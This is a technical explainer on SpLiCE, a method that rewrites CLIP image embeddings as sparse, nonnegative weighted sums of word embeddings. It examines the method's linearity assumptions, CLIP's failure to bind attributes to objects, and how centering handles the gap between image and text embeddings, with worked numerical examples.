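# Decomposing CLIP image embeddings into a sparse, nonnegative sum of words

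## CLIP embeddings and the idea of writing an image as a list of words

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns images and text into vectors of the same length, several hundred numbers each, so that the vectors for a photograph and a fitting caption point in similar directions. Developers use these vectors for image classification and search, and in systems that caption or generate images. The vectors work well, but people cannot read them. Someone looking at the numbers for a photograph of a zebra could not tell that the photograph shows a zebra.

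Several methods rewrite a CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of a few word vectors to make it readable. The image is then described by a short list of words, each with a weight. The best known of these is SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*.

### Two encoders, one space

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, which CLIP rescales to length one. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, the version Bhalla and colleagues used for their main experiments, an embedding has 512 numbers.

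Since all embeddings have the same length, only their directions differ, and the usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For vectors of length one, the denominator is 1, so the similarity is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

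In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step compares every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every text in the batch, which gives about 1.07 billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to real pairs. Training adjusts the image and text encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower all the others. The team had first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but gave that up because the model learned too slowly.

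CLIP is therefore trained only to score the right text for an image above the wrong ones, not to produce a description. This favors image embeddings that encode whatever distinguishes one caption from another, which is some reason to expect that words can describe those embeddings well.

### Classifying without training examples

The same comparison can be used to classify images. To choose among the classes zebra, horse and donkey, we put each name into the template "A photo of a {}", then run the three sentences through the text encoder and the image through the image encoder. The predicted class is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it involves no training on the classes. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. That matched the original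 ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by using the template instead of the bare class name. Web images rarely come with a single word as their text. A bare word can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one a bird and one a machine, and a dataset of pets has a class called "boxer", the dog breed, which the text encoder could as easily encode as the athlete. A dictionary of single words has the same problem, because it has one vector for "boxer" whether the image shows a dog or an athlete.

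Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP performed poorly at counting objects, classifying satellite images and detecting tumours in lymph nodes. A list of words derived from the embedding can contain only information that is in the embedding, so it probably has the same weaknesses.

### From similarity scores to a sum

One way to read an embedding is to compute its similarity to every word in a long vocabulary and list the highest-scoring words. Earlier work used such scores as inputs to classifiers. Bhalla and colleagues object that the scores are hard to interpret, since nearly every word gets one and many are negative. Near-synonyms are also a problem. If an image embedding equaled the vector for "zebra", and "horse" had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to "zebra", then "horse" would rank high even though "zebra" alone accounts for the whole embedding.

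A decomposition avoids this by asking which few word vectors, added together, rebuild the embedding. In the example "zebra" gets all the weight and "horse" gets none. The general form is

f(x) ≈ Cw, with w ≥ 0 and most entries of w equal to zero.

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x. The matrix C is the dictionary, and each of its columns is the text embedding of one concept, meaning a word or short phrase such as "coffee" or "birthday party". The vector w holds the weights. Written out, the right-hand side is w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … , one term for each concept. SpLiCE has a vocabulary of 15,000 concepts, so C has 512 rows and 15,000 columns. Of the 15,000 weights, Bhalla and colleagues recommend keeping some 10 to 30 above zero. (Image and text embeddings occupy different regions of CLIP's space, an offset known as the modality gap, and SpLiCE subtracts an average from each side before it solves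 for w.)

Bhalla and colleagues justify using so few words by citing earlier findings that users best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts, and that people describe an object with at most about 20 properties. There is also a mathematical reason. The dictionary has far more columns than rows, so many different weightings produce nearly the same vector, and the method needs a criterion for choosing among them. SpLiCE uses an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights and drives most weights to zero.

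The weights cannot be negative because negative weights are often hard to interpret. "Day" has an opposite in "night", but "tiger" has none, and "minus tiger" tells a reader little about a picture. Even when a word has an antonym, Bhalla and colleagues found that the two words do not point in opposite directions in CLIP's space. They included antonyms in the vocabulary as separate concepts instead.

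In one example from Bhalla and colleagues, SpLiCE assigns the largest weight, 0.09, to "zebra", followed by "africa" (0.05), "camels" (0.04), "ostrich" (0.03), and "grazing" and "short" (0.02 each).

The numbers are weights, not probabilities or percentages. Each shows how much of a word's vector goes into the sum, so "zebra" counts for almost twice as much as "africa". The weights are small partly because the penalty shrinks them. SpLiCE then rescales the sum to length one.

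The list of words is safer to read as a description of the embedding than as an inventory of the scene. "Zebra", "africa" and "grazing" read like keywords for a stock photograph, but "camels" and "ostrich" are harder to place. Those animals could be in the picture, or their vectors could supply a bit of dry grassland that "zebra" and "africa" leave out, and we cannot tell which from the list alone. The same problem arises with a photograph captioned "A knife stabbing an orange with a sad face". Its heaviest concept is "vitamin c", at 0.10, ahead of "oranges" at 0.08, and "depression" and "unhappy" appear further down. These all make sense as associations, even though a photograph cannot show vitamin C.

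### Named in advance or named afterwards

Two other approaches describe what a model computes in terms of concepts. A concept bottleneck model first scores an input on a list of named concepts, then makes its prediction from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes this as f(g(x)), where g might turn a knee x-ray into scores for features such as bone spurs, and f turns those scores into a grade of arthritis.

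A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a set of directions from a large collection of embeddings, so that any one embedding can be rebuilt from just a few of them. The learned directions have no names, so researchers name them afterwards, often by looking at the images that activate each one most strongly. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* applies this technique to models that, like CLIP, embed both images and text.

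With a fixed dictionary of words, nobody has to label concepts. Koh and colleagues needed ten clinical ratings for every x-ray and 112 attributes for their bird photographs, and *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still lists such labels as a challenge because they are harder to get than class labels. CLIP's text encoder supplies a vector for any word without these labels. However, the labels let Koh and colleagues measure how often their model was right about bone spurs, whereas SpLiCE's weights come from an optimisation that never checks them against a labelled image.

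The two also differ in purpose, because a bottleneck model is built to predict a particular target, while w has to reconstruct the whole embedding without being fitted to any task. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) therefore classes SpLiCE as primarily a method of interpretation. That is a fair description of its main use, although Bhalla and colleagues also trained classifiers on the decomposed embeddings.

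A sparse autoencoder learns directions that someone must then interpret, whereas a word dictionary starts with named directions and keeps their vectors fixed. The drawback is that an embedding may contain things for which the vocabulary has no word. An autoencoder can learn a separate direction for such a thing, but a word dictionary has to omit it or spread it across nearby words, and "camels" may be an example of this.

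### Earlier decompositions

The preference for few, nonnegative weights is older than CLIP. In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell published *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, which represents words as vectors whose entries are mostly zero and never negative. They used only text, and the dimensions of their vectors had no names in advance.

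Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, used named concepts to explain image classifiers. A classifier's last layer has one weight vector per class, and it scores an image for a class by taking the dot product of that vector with the image's features. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the class vector as a sum of concept vectors, adding one concept at a time and keeping every coefficient positive because they considered negated concepts harder to understand. They obtained the concept vectors from labeled images rather than text, by training a small classifier for each of 660 objects and parts, using about 30,000 images in which annotators had marked the concepts pixel by pixel.

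For one image that the network classified as a living room, the explanation attributed 24.8% of the score to "wall", 9.3% to "sofa" and 6.25% to "table". It also listed a residual of 40.2% that no concept covered. SpLiCE's word lists don't include a residual, so a reader who sees only the words can't tell how much of the embedding the words leave out.

In 2023, Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal applied this idea to CLIP in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*. Their method, IP-OMP, writes a CLIP image embedding as a sparse sum of CLIP text embeddings. It is a form of matching pursuit, a greedy procedure. At each step, it picks the concept that best accounts for the part of the embedding still unexplained, then refits the weights. It stops when the list reaches the desired length.

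IP-OMP differs from SpLiCE in its vocabulary and in allowing negative weights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues took their concepts from earlier work that had asked the language model GPT-3 for the features most useful in recognising each class of a dataset, so every classification task had its own dictionary. After nine steps, an image of a tiger had positive weights on "black and white striped fur" and "prey animal", and negative weights on "salty flavor" and "witch". Most concepts in the dictionary, like "witch", don't describe a tiger, so the negative weight doesn't explain why the method selected this concept and not thousands of others.

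Chattopadhyay and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the weights, and the classifier could compensate for some odd choices of phrase. For example, an image of an aircraft carrier got a large weight on "originated in Sussex, England", but that phrase had almost no effect on the classifier's prediction. Someone reading only the list doesn't have the benefit of this correction.

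In February 2024, Bhalla and colleagues released SpLiCE, which replaced the task-specific dictionaries with one general vocabulary of common words from image captions and required every weight to be nonnegative. It also needed no trained classifier, because the rebuilt embedding can replace the original in zero-shot classification. An early version used 10,000 single words, and the NeurIPS 2024 version added 5,000 two-word phrases. Both versions assume that CLIP is linear in concepts, meaning that the embedding of a picture with several things in it is close to a weighted sum of the embeddings of those things. Bhalla and colleagues call this their most critical assumption.

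## When an image embedding can be a sum of word embeddings

Bhalla and colleagues argue that a CLIP image embedding equals a sparse, nonnegative sum of word vectors if four conditions hold, one of which is linearity. They do not claim that CLIP meets the conditions exactly. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an embedding that breaks one may still be close to a sum of word vectors.

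### Concepts, noise and four conditions

The conditions assume a simple model of how images and captions are produced. Each image has a list of nonnegative numbers, ω (omega), which records how prominent each of k concepts is in the scene, with a zero for any absent concept. A second list, ε (epsilon), holds whatever carries no meaning, such as the lighting and camera angle of a photograph or a caption writer's choice between two synonyms. An image is a function of the two lists, h_img(ω, ε), and a text is another, h_txt(ω, ε). CLIP applies its image encoder f to the image and its text encoder g to the text.

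1. Each image contains few concepts. At most α entries of ω are above zero, with α far smaller than k.
2. CLIP ignores the noise. Changing ε leaves the embedding as it was.
3. CLIP is linear in the concepts. The embedding of a combined ω is the same combination of the separate embeddings.
4. The encoders agree. An image and a text with the same ω have the same embedding.

Bhalla and colleagues consider the first condition natural because everyday images are simple, and they note that CLIP's training encourages the second and fourth. The fourth still fails in practice because of the modality gap, which the centering step in SpLiCE is meant to remove.

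The first condition is harder to meet in crowded scenes. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the similarity between a photograph and the names of the objects in it fell as the number of objects grew. Beyond six to eight objects, the photographs were about as close to those names as images of random noise were.

The distinction between ω and ε is also blurry. Camera and lighting are the standard examples of ε, yet SpLiCE's word lists for photographs include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw". We could count these as concepts because they have names, and ε would then include only what the vocabulary has no word for. CLIP seems to encode some of that too, since SpLiCE reconstructs the original vectors imperfectly.

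The third condition cannot hold exactly, because it requires that doubling every entry of ω double the embedding, and CLIP rescales every embedding to length one. At best, the embedding points in the same direction as a linear function of ω.

### The proof and its fifth assumption

Proposition 1 in Bhalla and colleagues' appendix derives the sum of words from these conditions. Let eᵢ be the list that contains concept i at strength one and nothing else. Any ω is then ω₁e₁ + ω₂e₂ + … . The second condition allows us to drop ε, and the third allows the encoder to treat each concept separately:

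f(x) = ω₁ f(h_img(e₁)) + ω₂ f(h_img(e₂)) + …

Each f(h_img(eᵢ)) is the embedding of an image that shows concept i alone. By the fourth condition, it equals g(h_txt(eᵢ)), the embedding of a text that expresses concept i alone. The last step replaces that text with a single word from the vocabulary, which turns the right-hand side into Cw with w = ω. The weights are nonnegative because ω is, and few are nonzero because of the first condition.

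That last step also assumes that the embedding of the word "zebra" is the vector of the pure concept zebra. The main text lists only four conditions, and this one appears in the proof as "Assumption 5". Even with all five, the proposition shows only that suitable weights exist, not that SpLiCE finds them among the many others that fit almost as well.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) makes the fifth assumption look doubtful. Trager and colleagues took captions of the form "an image of a [adjective] [noun]", using the 115 adjectives and 245 nouns in the MIT-States dataset, and looked for the vectors, one per adjective and one per noun, whose sums come closest to the caption embeddings. The best vector for a noun is an average of the embeddings of all the captions that contain it, adjusted for the overall mean. They call these averages "ideal words", and they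 differ from the embeddings of real words.

The average squared distance between a caption's embedding and its sum of ideal words was 0.23. It was 0.43 with real words, which were taken from captions such as "image of a [noun]" and averaged in pairs, and 0.78 between two captions from the set. Real words did even worse on UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, where the averages were 0.51 for real words, 0.16 for ideal words and 0.58 between two captions. SpLiCE fits its weights and centers its vectors, so its error with real words could be smaller.

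Classification with real words was more accurate than these distances suggest. On MIT-States, it gave the right adjective and noun for 10.0% of images, compared with 11.5% for ideal words and 7.7% for the full captions. On the shoes, accuracy was 8.4% with real words and 12.4% with the full captions.

Trager and colleagues found that sums of word embeddings approximate phrase embeddings less well when the phrases include idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "black friday". "Green house" is similar, because the noun changes what the adjective means.

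### Adding two pictures together

Bhalla and colleagues tested the linearity condition directly. They put one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter, then embedded the canvas and each image separately. For text, they joined two captions end to end. They then looked for the two weights that best rebuild the joint embedding from its parts:

z_ab ≈ w_a z_a + w_b z_b

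The first four columns below give their results. The last column is one minus the squared cosine, which is the share of the joint embedding's squared length that the two parts do not explain.

| Inputs | First weight | Second weight | Cosine | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 42% |
| CIFAR100 images | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 44% |
| MIT-States images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 42% |
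| COCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 23% |

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the joint embedding is approximately the average of its parts, and they treat this as preliminary evidence of linearity. For images, the approximation is loose, with a cosine of 0.76. The square of that is 0.58, so 42% of the squared length lies in directions that neither picture accounts for.

Weights near 0.5 are also weaker evidence than they look. Bhalla and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between pairs of COCO photographs. The average of two vectors with that similarity has a length of about 0.8, but the joint embedding has length one, so both weights would be about 0.62 if the joint embedding lay midway between its parts. The actual weights are lower because the fit is imperfect.

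The similarity of 0.3 also means that image embeddings share a common direction, which alone raises the cosine. If the canvas were no more similar to its two pictures than ordinary photographs are to each other, the best weights would be 0.23 each and the cosine would still be 0.37. The measured 0.76 is far higher, so the two pictures clearly matter. But SpLiCE subtracts the shared direction before it decomposes an image. That would lower the cosine from 0.76 to roughly 0.6, assuming that the canvases share this direction as much as ordinary photographs do.

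The test also covers only the easiest kind of combination, because two pictures in separate corners do not interact. "Zebra" and "grazing" are harder to combine because they describe the same patch of an image. The test also adds only image embeddings, so it provides no evidence that word embeddings could replace them in the sum.

### Sums of objects and sums of concepts

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, later tested additivity on two-object scenes whose contents they controlled. They computed a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contain it, then approximated each scene's embedding by adding the vectors of its two objects. For one set of rendered images, these sums explained 75% of the variation among CLIP's embeddings, or 84% when an object had a separate vector for each position.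 For captions, the figures were 90% and 92%. A network with random weights reached 47% and 53% on the rendered images, so CLIP's training accounts for only part of this additivity.

Subtracting one object's vector from a scene's embedding and adding another's also produced a vector close to the embedding of the scene with the second object in place of the first.

The pieces in that experiment are whole objects, with color and shape already combined. The evidence is weaker when the pieces are single concepts, as they mostly are in SpLiCE. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, gave each value of each concept, such as each shape, size or color, its own vector. Across several families of image encoders, including CLIP, sums of these vectors explained about 40% to 60% of the variation in the embeddings,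 compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for whole objects, because they come from a stricter measure that stops a few dominant directions from inflating the score. They are still consistent with the linearity test, in which addition captures much of the embedding but also misses much of it.

The random baselines matter for text too. Trager and colleagues found that even in an untrained text encoder, the embeddings of captions built from the same template can be approximated fairly well as sums, because the captions share words. The pattern that links "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which have no words in common, appeared only after training.

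### Red cube, blue sphere

A sum doesn't record the order or grouping of its terms. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere and a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere both contain the concepts red, cube, blue and sphere. If the concepts are single words, both pictures have the same ω, and any difference in pairing must belong to ε. The conditions assume that CLIP ignores ε, so they imply that the two pictures have identical embeddings. Researchers call the ability to tell such scenes apart binding, and they call a model that lacks it a "bag of words".

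CLIP behaves like a bag of words when it compares images with text. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested it on images of two objects, each paired with a correct caption and one with the objects' attributes swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 50% to 56% of the time on three datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

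The image embeddings do contain the pairing of objects with their attributes. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each object to read its color or other attribute from the embedding, then tested it on combinations it had not seen in training. The classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time for images and at least 99% of the time for text. As a control, they trained encoders to register which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Classifiers on those embeddings reached only 66% for images and 85% for text. Accuracy on CLIP's image embeddings did fall as the number of objects in a scene grew, from about 90% with two to around 60% with many.

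These results are evidence against the conditions, because CLIP's image embeddings do change when only the pairing changes. SpLiCE's weights might therefore differ somewhat between the two pictures. One list might give "red" a slightly higher weight or include an extra word, but the reader could not tell from this which object was red.

A result from Trager and colleagues helps explain where addition fails. If we read CLIP's similarity scores as log-probabilities, the caption embeddings split exactly into an adjective part and a noun part only if adjective and noun are independent given the image. Suppose a caption for the picture of the red cube and blue sphere names one of the two objects at random. "Red" and "cube" each have a probability of one half. If adjective and noun were independent, "red cube" and "blue cube" would each have a probability of one quarter, but their true probabilities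 are one half and zero. This problem does not arise when the picture contains a single object.

Koishigarina and colleagues reduced much of the mismatch between images and captions by multiplying every text embedding by one learned matrix, leaving CLIP unchanged. The share of correct choices on one dataset rose from 58% to 95%. The matrix works on the embedding of a whole caption, which already encodes which color goes with which shape. It would not help with a sum of single-word embeddings, because "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" add up to the same vector whether the cube is red or blue, and multiplying by the matrix doesn't change that.

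A two-word entry such as "red cube" could express the pairing, and SpLiCE's vocabulary includes some phrases. But CLIP scores the correct and the swapped caption almost equally, so a decomposition that relies on the same text vectors could easily give weight to "blue cube" and "red sphere" instead of "red cube" and "blue sphere".

### Is the limit built into CLIP?

Kang and colleagues argue that no CLIP-like model can avoid this problem. They require an image of two objects to be closer to the names of those objects than to the name of any absent object. To place the image, they maximise its similarity to the two single-object embeddings minus its similarity to all the others. If the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out when added, the best position lies along the sum of the two (Lemma 1).

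Lemma 2 adds attributes. Images of a red car and a black car should stay closer to each other than to an image of a ball, so Kang and colleagues write the embedding of a red car as the car vector, slightly shrunk, plus a small step towards the text vector for "red". When "red" and "black" suit cars and balls equally well, the steps have the same size for both objects. A red car with a black ball then gives

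(car + ball, shrunk) + (step towards red) + (step towards black),

and so does a black car with a red ball. Kang and colleagues derive similar contradictions for spatial relations and negation. A word list has trouble with these as well, since "cup", "plate" and "left" do not tell us which object is on the left.

Lemma 1 does not follow from the proof's starting requirement. That requirement is a set of inequalities that many positions can satisfy, but the lemma allows only the position that maximises one particular score. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) restated the requirements and showed that suitable embeddings exist in a space with as few as two dimensions for each object in the scene. Any proof of impossibility must therefore add an assumption. It is enough to assume that a caption's vector depends only on which words the caption contains, because swapped captions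 then have the same vector and no image encoder can tell them apart. A sum of single-word vectors with fixed weights meets that assumption by construction, so the case for the limit is stronger for SpLiCE's word lists than for CLIP.

Lo attributes CLIP's own failure largely to its training. Learning the pairing helps a model only when training contrasts a caption with another made of the same words, such as its swapped version. This almost never happens with captions from the web, so a model that ignores pairing has nearly the same training loss as one that gets it right.

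Uselis and colleagues trained small CLIP-like models from scratch on artificial scenes. With enough combinations in the training data, the models learned to bind colors and shapes that never appeared together in training. These models combined concepts by something closer to multiplication than addition. If future versions of CLIP learn to bind in the same way, sums of single words will probably describe their embeddings less well.

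## Centering to remove the offset between images and text

Because of the modality gap, CLIP is far from meeting the fourth condition, that an image and a text with the same content have the same embedding. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Liang, Zhang and colleagues showed that image and text embeddings do not overlap. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026), Sharma and Saxena searched a mixed collection of photographs and captions for the items most similar to a query. Items of the same type as the query nearly always came first, so a photograph's own caption ranked behind other photographs.

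Bhalla and colleagues measured the gap on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The average similarity was about 0.3 between pairs of captions and between pairs of photographs, but close to zero between a photograph and a caption.

These averages give a rough estimate of the distance between the image and text means. If vectors of length one have an average similarity of 0.3, their mean has a squared length of about 0.3 and a length of about 0.55. If the average similarity between the two groups is zero, their means are at right angles, so the distance between them is √(0.3 + 0.3), or about 0.77. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, found similar distances on COCO, 0.71 for an OpenCLIP model and 0.81 for an OpenAI model, using embeddings reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder.

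### The recipe

SpLiCE shifts the image embeddings and the text embeddings so that each group has its mean at the origin. Let σ(x) = x/‖x‖, which rescales a vector to length one.

1. Average the embeddings of COCO's training images to get μ_img, and average the text embeddings of the 15,000 concepts to get μ_con.
2. Replace the image embedding z_img with z = σ(z_img − μ_img). Replace each column g(i) of the dictionary C with cᵢ = σ(g(i) − μ_con).
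3. Solve for a few nonnegative weights w such that Cw ≈ z.
4. To rebuild the embedding, rescale Cw to length one, add μ_img and rescale again.

The last step adds the image mean, not the concept mean, so the rebuilt vector lies among the image embeddings and can replace the original. After step 2, all three average similarities on COCO are zero.

Centering also makes the word vectors less similar to one another. Bhalla and colleagues compared 71 words with their antonyms and found an average similarity of 0.72 before centering and 0.14 after it. Much of an uncentered word vector is a component that all words share, so every sum of words contains a lot of it. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) subtracts the concept mean even though it uses SpLiCE to decompose a classifier's text prompts, where there is no modality gap to close. Otherwise, the shared component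 could dominate the fit and obscure the differences between concepts.

### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have only three numbers. The first stands for dogs and the second for grass. The third marks the modality, and is positive for images and negative for text. We want to decompose a photograph of a dog on grass with a dictionary of two words:

- image: (0.48, 0.36, 0.8)
- "dog": (0.6, 0, −0.8)
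- "grass": (0, 0.6, −0.8)

All three vectors have length one. The similarity of the image to "dog" is 0.48 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.352, and its similarity to "grass" is −0.424. Adding a positive amount of either word or both moves the sum away from the image, so the best nonnegative weights are both zero. The list of words is then empty, even though "dog" and "grass" are exactly the right words.

Now let the image mean be (0, 0, 0.8) and the concept mean be (0, 0, −0.8). Subtracting the image mean from the image leaves (0.48, 0.36, 0), which has length 0.6, so rescaling it to unit length gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). Centering and rescaling the words in the same way, using the concept mean, turns "dog" into (1, 0, 0) and "grass" into (0, 1, 0). The image is now exactly 0.8 times "dog" plus 0.6 times "grass". SpLiCE's ℓ1 penalty would lower each weight by λ, so λ = 0.2 would give weights of 0.6 and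 0.4.

In CLIP itself, similarities between images and texts are mostly near zero rather than clearly negative, but the sparsity penalty makes near-zero similarities almost as bad. A concept can enter an empty list only if its similarity to the image exceeds the penalty weight λ, which Bhalla and colleagues set to around 0.2 or 0.3 for most datasets. Without centering, few words would exceed it.

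### The length that rescaling discards

We still have to rebuild the original embedding, (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). Adding the image mean to Cw = (0.8, 0.6, 0) gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.8). This points in a different direction from the original, with a cosine of 0.968 between them, even though the decomposition was exact.

The error comes from step 2. Before rescaling, the centered image had length 0.6, and the recipe does not keep that number. Kamiya and colleagues call it ρ:

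ρ = ‖z_img − μ_img‖, so z_img = μ_img + ρz

Kamiya and colleagues correct this by multiplying Cw by ρ before adding the mean. In the example, 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + (0, 0, 0.8) gives the original image embedding. The error before the final rescaling is ρ‖Cw − z‖, which is zero when the decomposition is exact. They derive this for text prompts and the concept mean, but the algebra is the same for images.

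The toy image exaggerates the problem because its mean is so long. On COCO, the mean has length 0.55, so a typical ρ is about √0.7, or 0.84. Without the correction, an exact decomposition would give a cosine of about 0.997, a negligible loss for most purposes.

However, ρ varies between images and is smaller for those that resemble the average image. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, defined an image's conformity as its average similarity to all the others in a dataset, and found that the image's similarity to the mean vector predicts its conformity almost perfectly. They also found that frequent concepts lie closer to the mean than rare ones. Thus ρ roughly measures how unusual an image is, which the word weights don't capture.

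### How much of the rebuilt vector is the mean?

The length of Cw matters more than ρ. The ℓ1 penalty shrinks the weights, so Cw is usually much shorter than z. In the zebra example, the six largest weights add up to 0.25. A weighted sum of unit vectors cannot be longer than the sum of the weights, so those six concepts together contribute a vector of length at most 0.25, less than half the length of the mean.

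Bhalla and colleagues describe this step inconsistently. They write that they rescale Cw to length one before adding the mean, but their printed formula, σ(Cw + μ_img), adds the mean to Cw without rescaling it. Suppose that Cw points in exactly the right direction. For a typical COCO photograph, the rebuilt vector has a cosine of about 0.997 with the original if Cw has length one, but only about 0.85 if Cw has length 0.25. The mean alone would have a cosine of about 0.55 with the original, so a reconstruction score computed after restoring the mean includes some similarity that comes from the mean rather than the words.

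The balance also affects classification. Let s be the length of Cw and d its direction. The score of a class with text embedding t is, apart from a final division that is the same for every class,

s(t · d) + t · μ_img.

The first term depends on the image, and the second gives each class a bonus or penalty that is the same for every image. As s shrinks, the second term has more influence on which class is chosen, and in the limit every image gets the same class.

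We can see this by adding a class "car" to the example, with the text embedding (0.48, −0.64, −0.6). This embedding is at right angles to d = (0.8, 0.6, 0), so there is no evidence for a car in the image. But the third number is less negative for "car" than for "dog", so adding the mean back lowers the score for "car" less than the score for "dog".

| Length of Cw | Score for "dog" | Score for "car" | Predicted class |
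|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.16 | −0.48 | dog |
| 0.6 (the correct ρ) | −0.35 | −0.48 | dog |
| 0.2 | −0.54 | −0.48 | car |

All three rows have the same words and relative weights and differ only in length. The prediction is wrong when the length is below one third.

Sharma and Saxena measured an effect of this kind in real models. They subtracted a fixed offset from each image, the average position of images along the main direction of the gap, and left the texts unchanged. This is mathematically the same as adding a fixed number to each class's score. The subtraction changed 27% of zero-shot predictions, averaged over three encoders and five datasets. Accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7%, because 5.8% of the images went from wrong to right while 7.8% went from right to wrong. Removing the whole offset is more drastic than getting its size somewhat wrong, but the result shows that many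 predictions can change while accuracy changes little, and a method meant to explain CLIP's predictions should preserve the wrong ones too.

### What happens without centering

Bhalla and colleagues ran SpLiCE with and without centering. On CIFAR100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, leaving out centering lowered zero-shot accuracy and made the rebuilt embeddings less similar to the originals. On COCO, it made the chosen concepts less similar to the words in the human captions.

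This is good evidence that SpLiCE needs some form of alignment. Centering closes the gap between images and text and also spreads the concepts apart, so we can't tell from this test how much each effect contributes to the benefit. The test also compared centering only with no centering, not with other ways of aligning images and text.

SpLiCE adds the mean back because users compare its output with uncentered text. This step seems to matter more for compatibility than for accuracy. Sharma and Saxena found that zero-shot accuracy rose by 2.5 points when they centered both images and texts and left them centered. Dhimoïla and colleagues found a gain of 2 points on ImageNet, averaged over six models.

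Subtracting the mean could also remove useful information about the images, so Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the image mean. The result was "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post" with centered concepts, and "closeup", "flickr" and "posed" with uncentered ones. They conclude that centering removes information about the modality and little that distinguishes one image from another.

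The words mostly describe photographs in general, but they also describe COCO, whose photographs come from Flickr. "Posed" and "closeup" are properties that some pictures have and others lack. Subtracting the mean changes the zero point for these properties without erasing them, so the weights describe how an image differs from the average COCO photograph. A picture that looks as posed as the average one may not get the word "posed".

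### Is the gap one constant offset?

Centering closes the gap completely only if the gap is a constant offset, with the same vector separating every image from its matching text. Several findings suggest that it is. Sharma and Saxena pooled image and text embeddings and found the direction along which the pool varies most. In 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, that direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image mean and the text mean. Levi and Gilboa could tell COCO's images from its captions with 100% accuracy using just two of CLIP's 512 coordinates. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) also found that two coordinates were enough.

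*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that the distance between an image and its caption is nearly the same for all pairs, and cites earlier work that approximated the gap with a constant vector. Equal distances alone don't establish that the gap is constant, because the image and caption could be separated in a different direction in each pair, and then no single shift would close every gap.

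Levi and Gilboa give evidence against a constant offset in CLIP's embeddings before they are rescaled to length one. They found that images lie near the surface of one ellipsoid and captions near the surface of another. Each ellipsoid is tilted, and its center is about as far from the origin as the ellipsoid is large. Subtracting the means moves both centers to the origin but doesn't make the two shapes match.

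Dhimoïla and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text embeddings can still be told apart after centering. Centering reduced the distance between the two means to zero, and a linear classifier that had separated images from texts every time was then right only 50% of the time, which is chance. But when they measured how far each embedding was from its tenth-nearest image embedding and labelled everything beyond a certain distance as text, they were still right 99% of the time. Sharma and Saxena likewise found that images and texts remained distinguishable after centering in 21 of their 23 combinations.

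To find out what the remaining difference consists of, Dhimoïla and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a million image-caption pairs, with a mild penalty that encouraged an image and its caption to activate the same features. Most features became active for both images and text. Some responded almost only to images, including one for badly cropped pictures and one for logos, and others almost only to text, including one for lists of names. When they removed these one-sided features, the accuracy of the distance test fell from 99% to 63%.

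SpLiCE's dictionary contains only text vectors. If part of an image embedding lies in directions in which only image embeddings vary, a sum of word vectors will probably reconstruct that part badly, whichever mean we subtract first. This poor fit could explain some of the difference between SpLiCE's reconstructions and the original embeddings.

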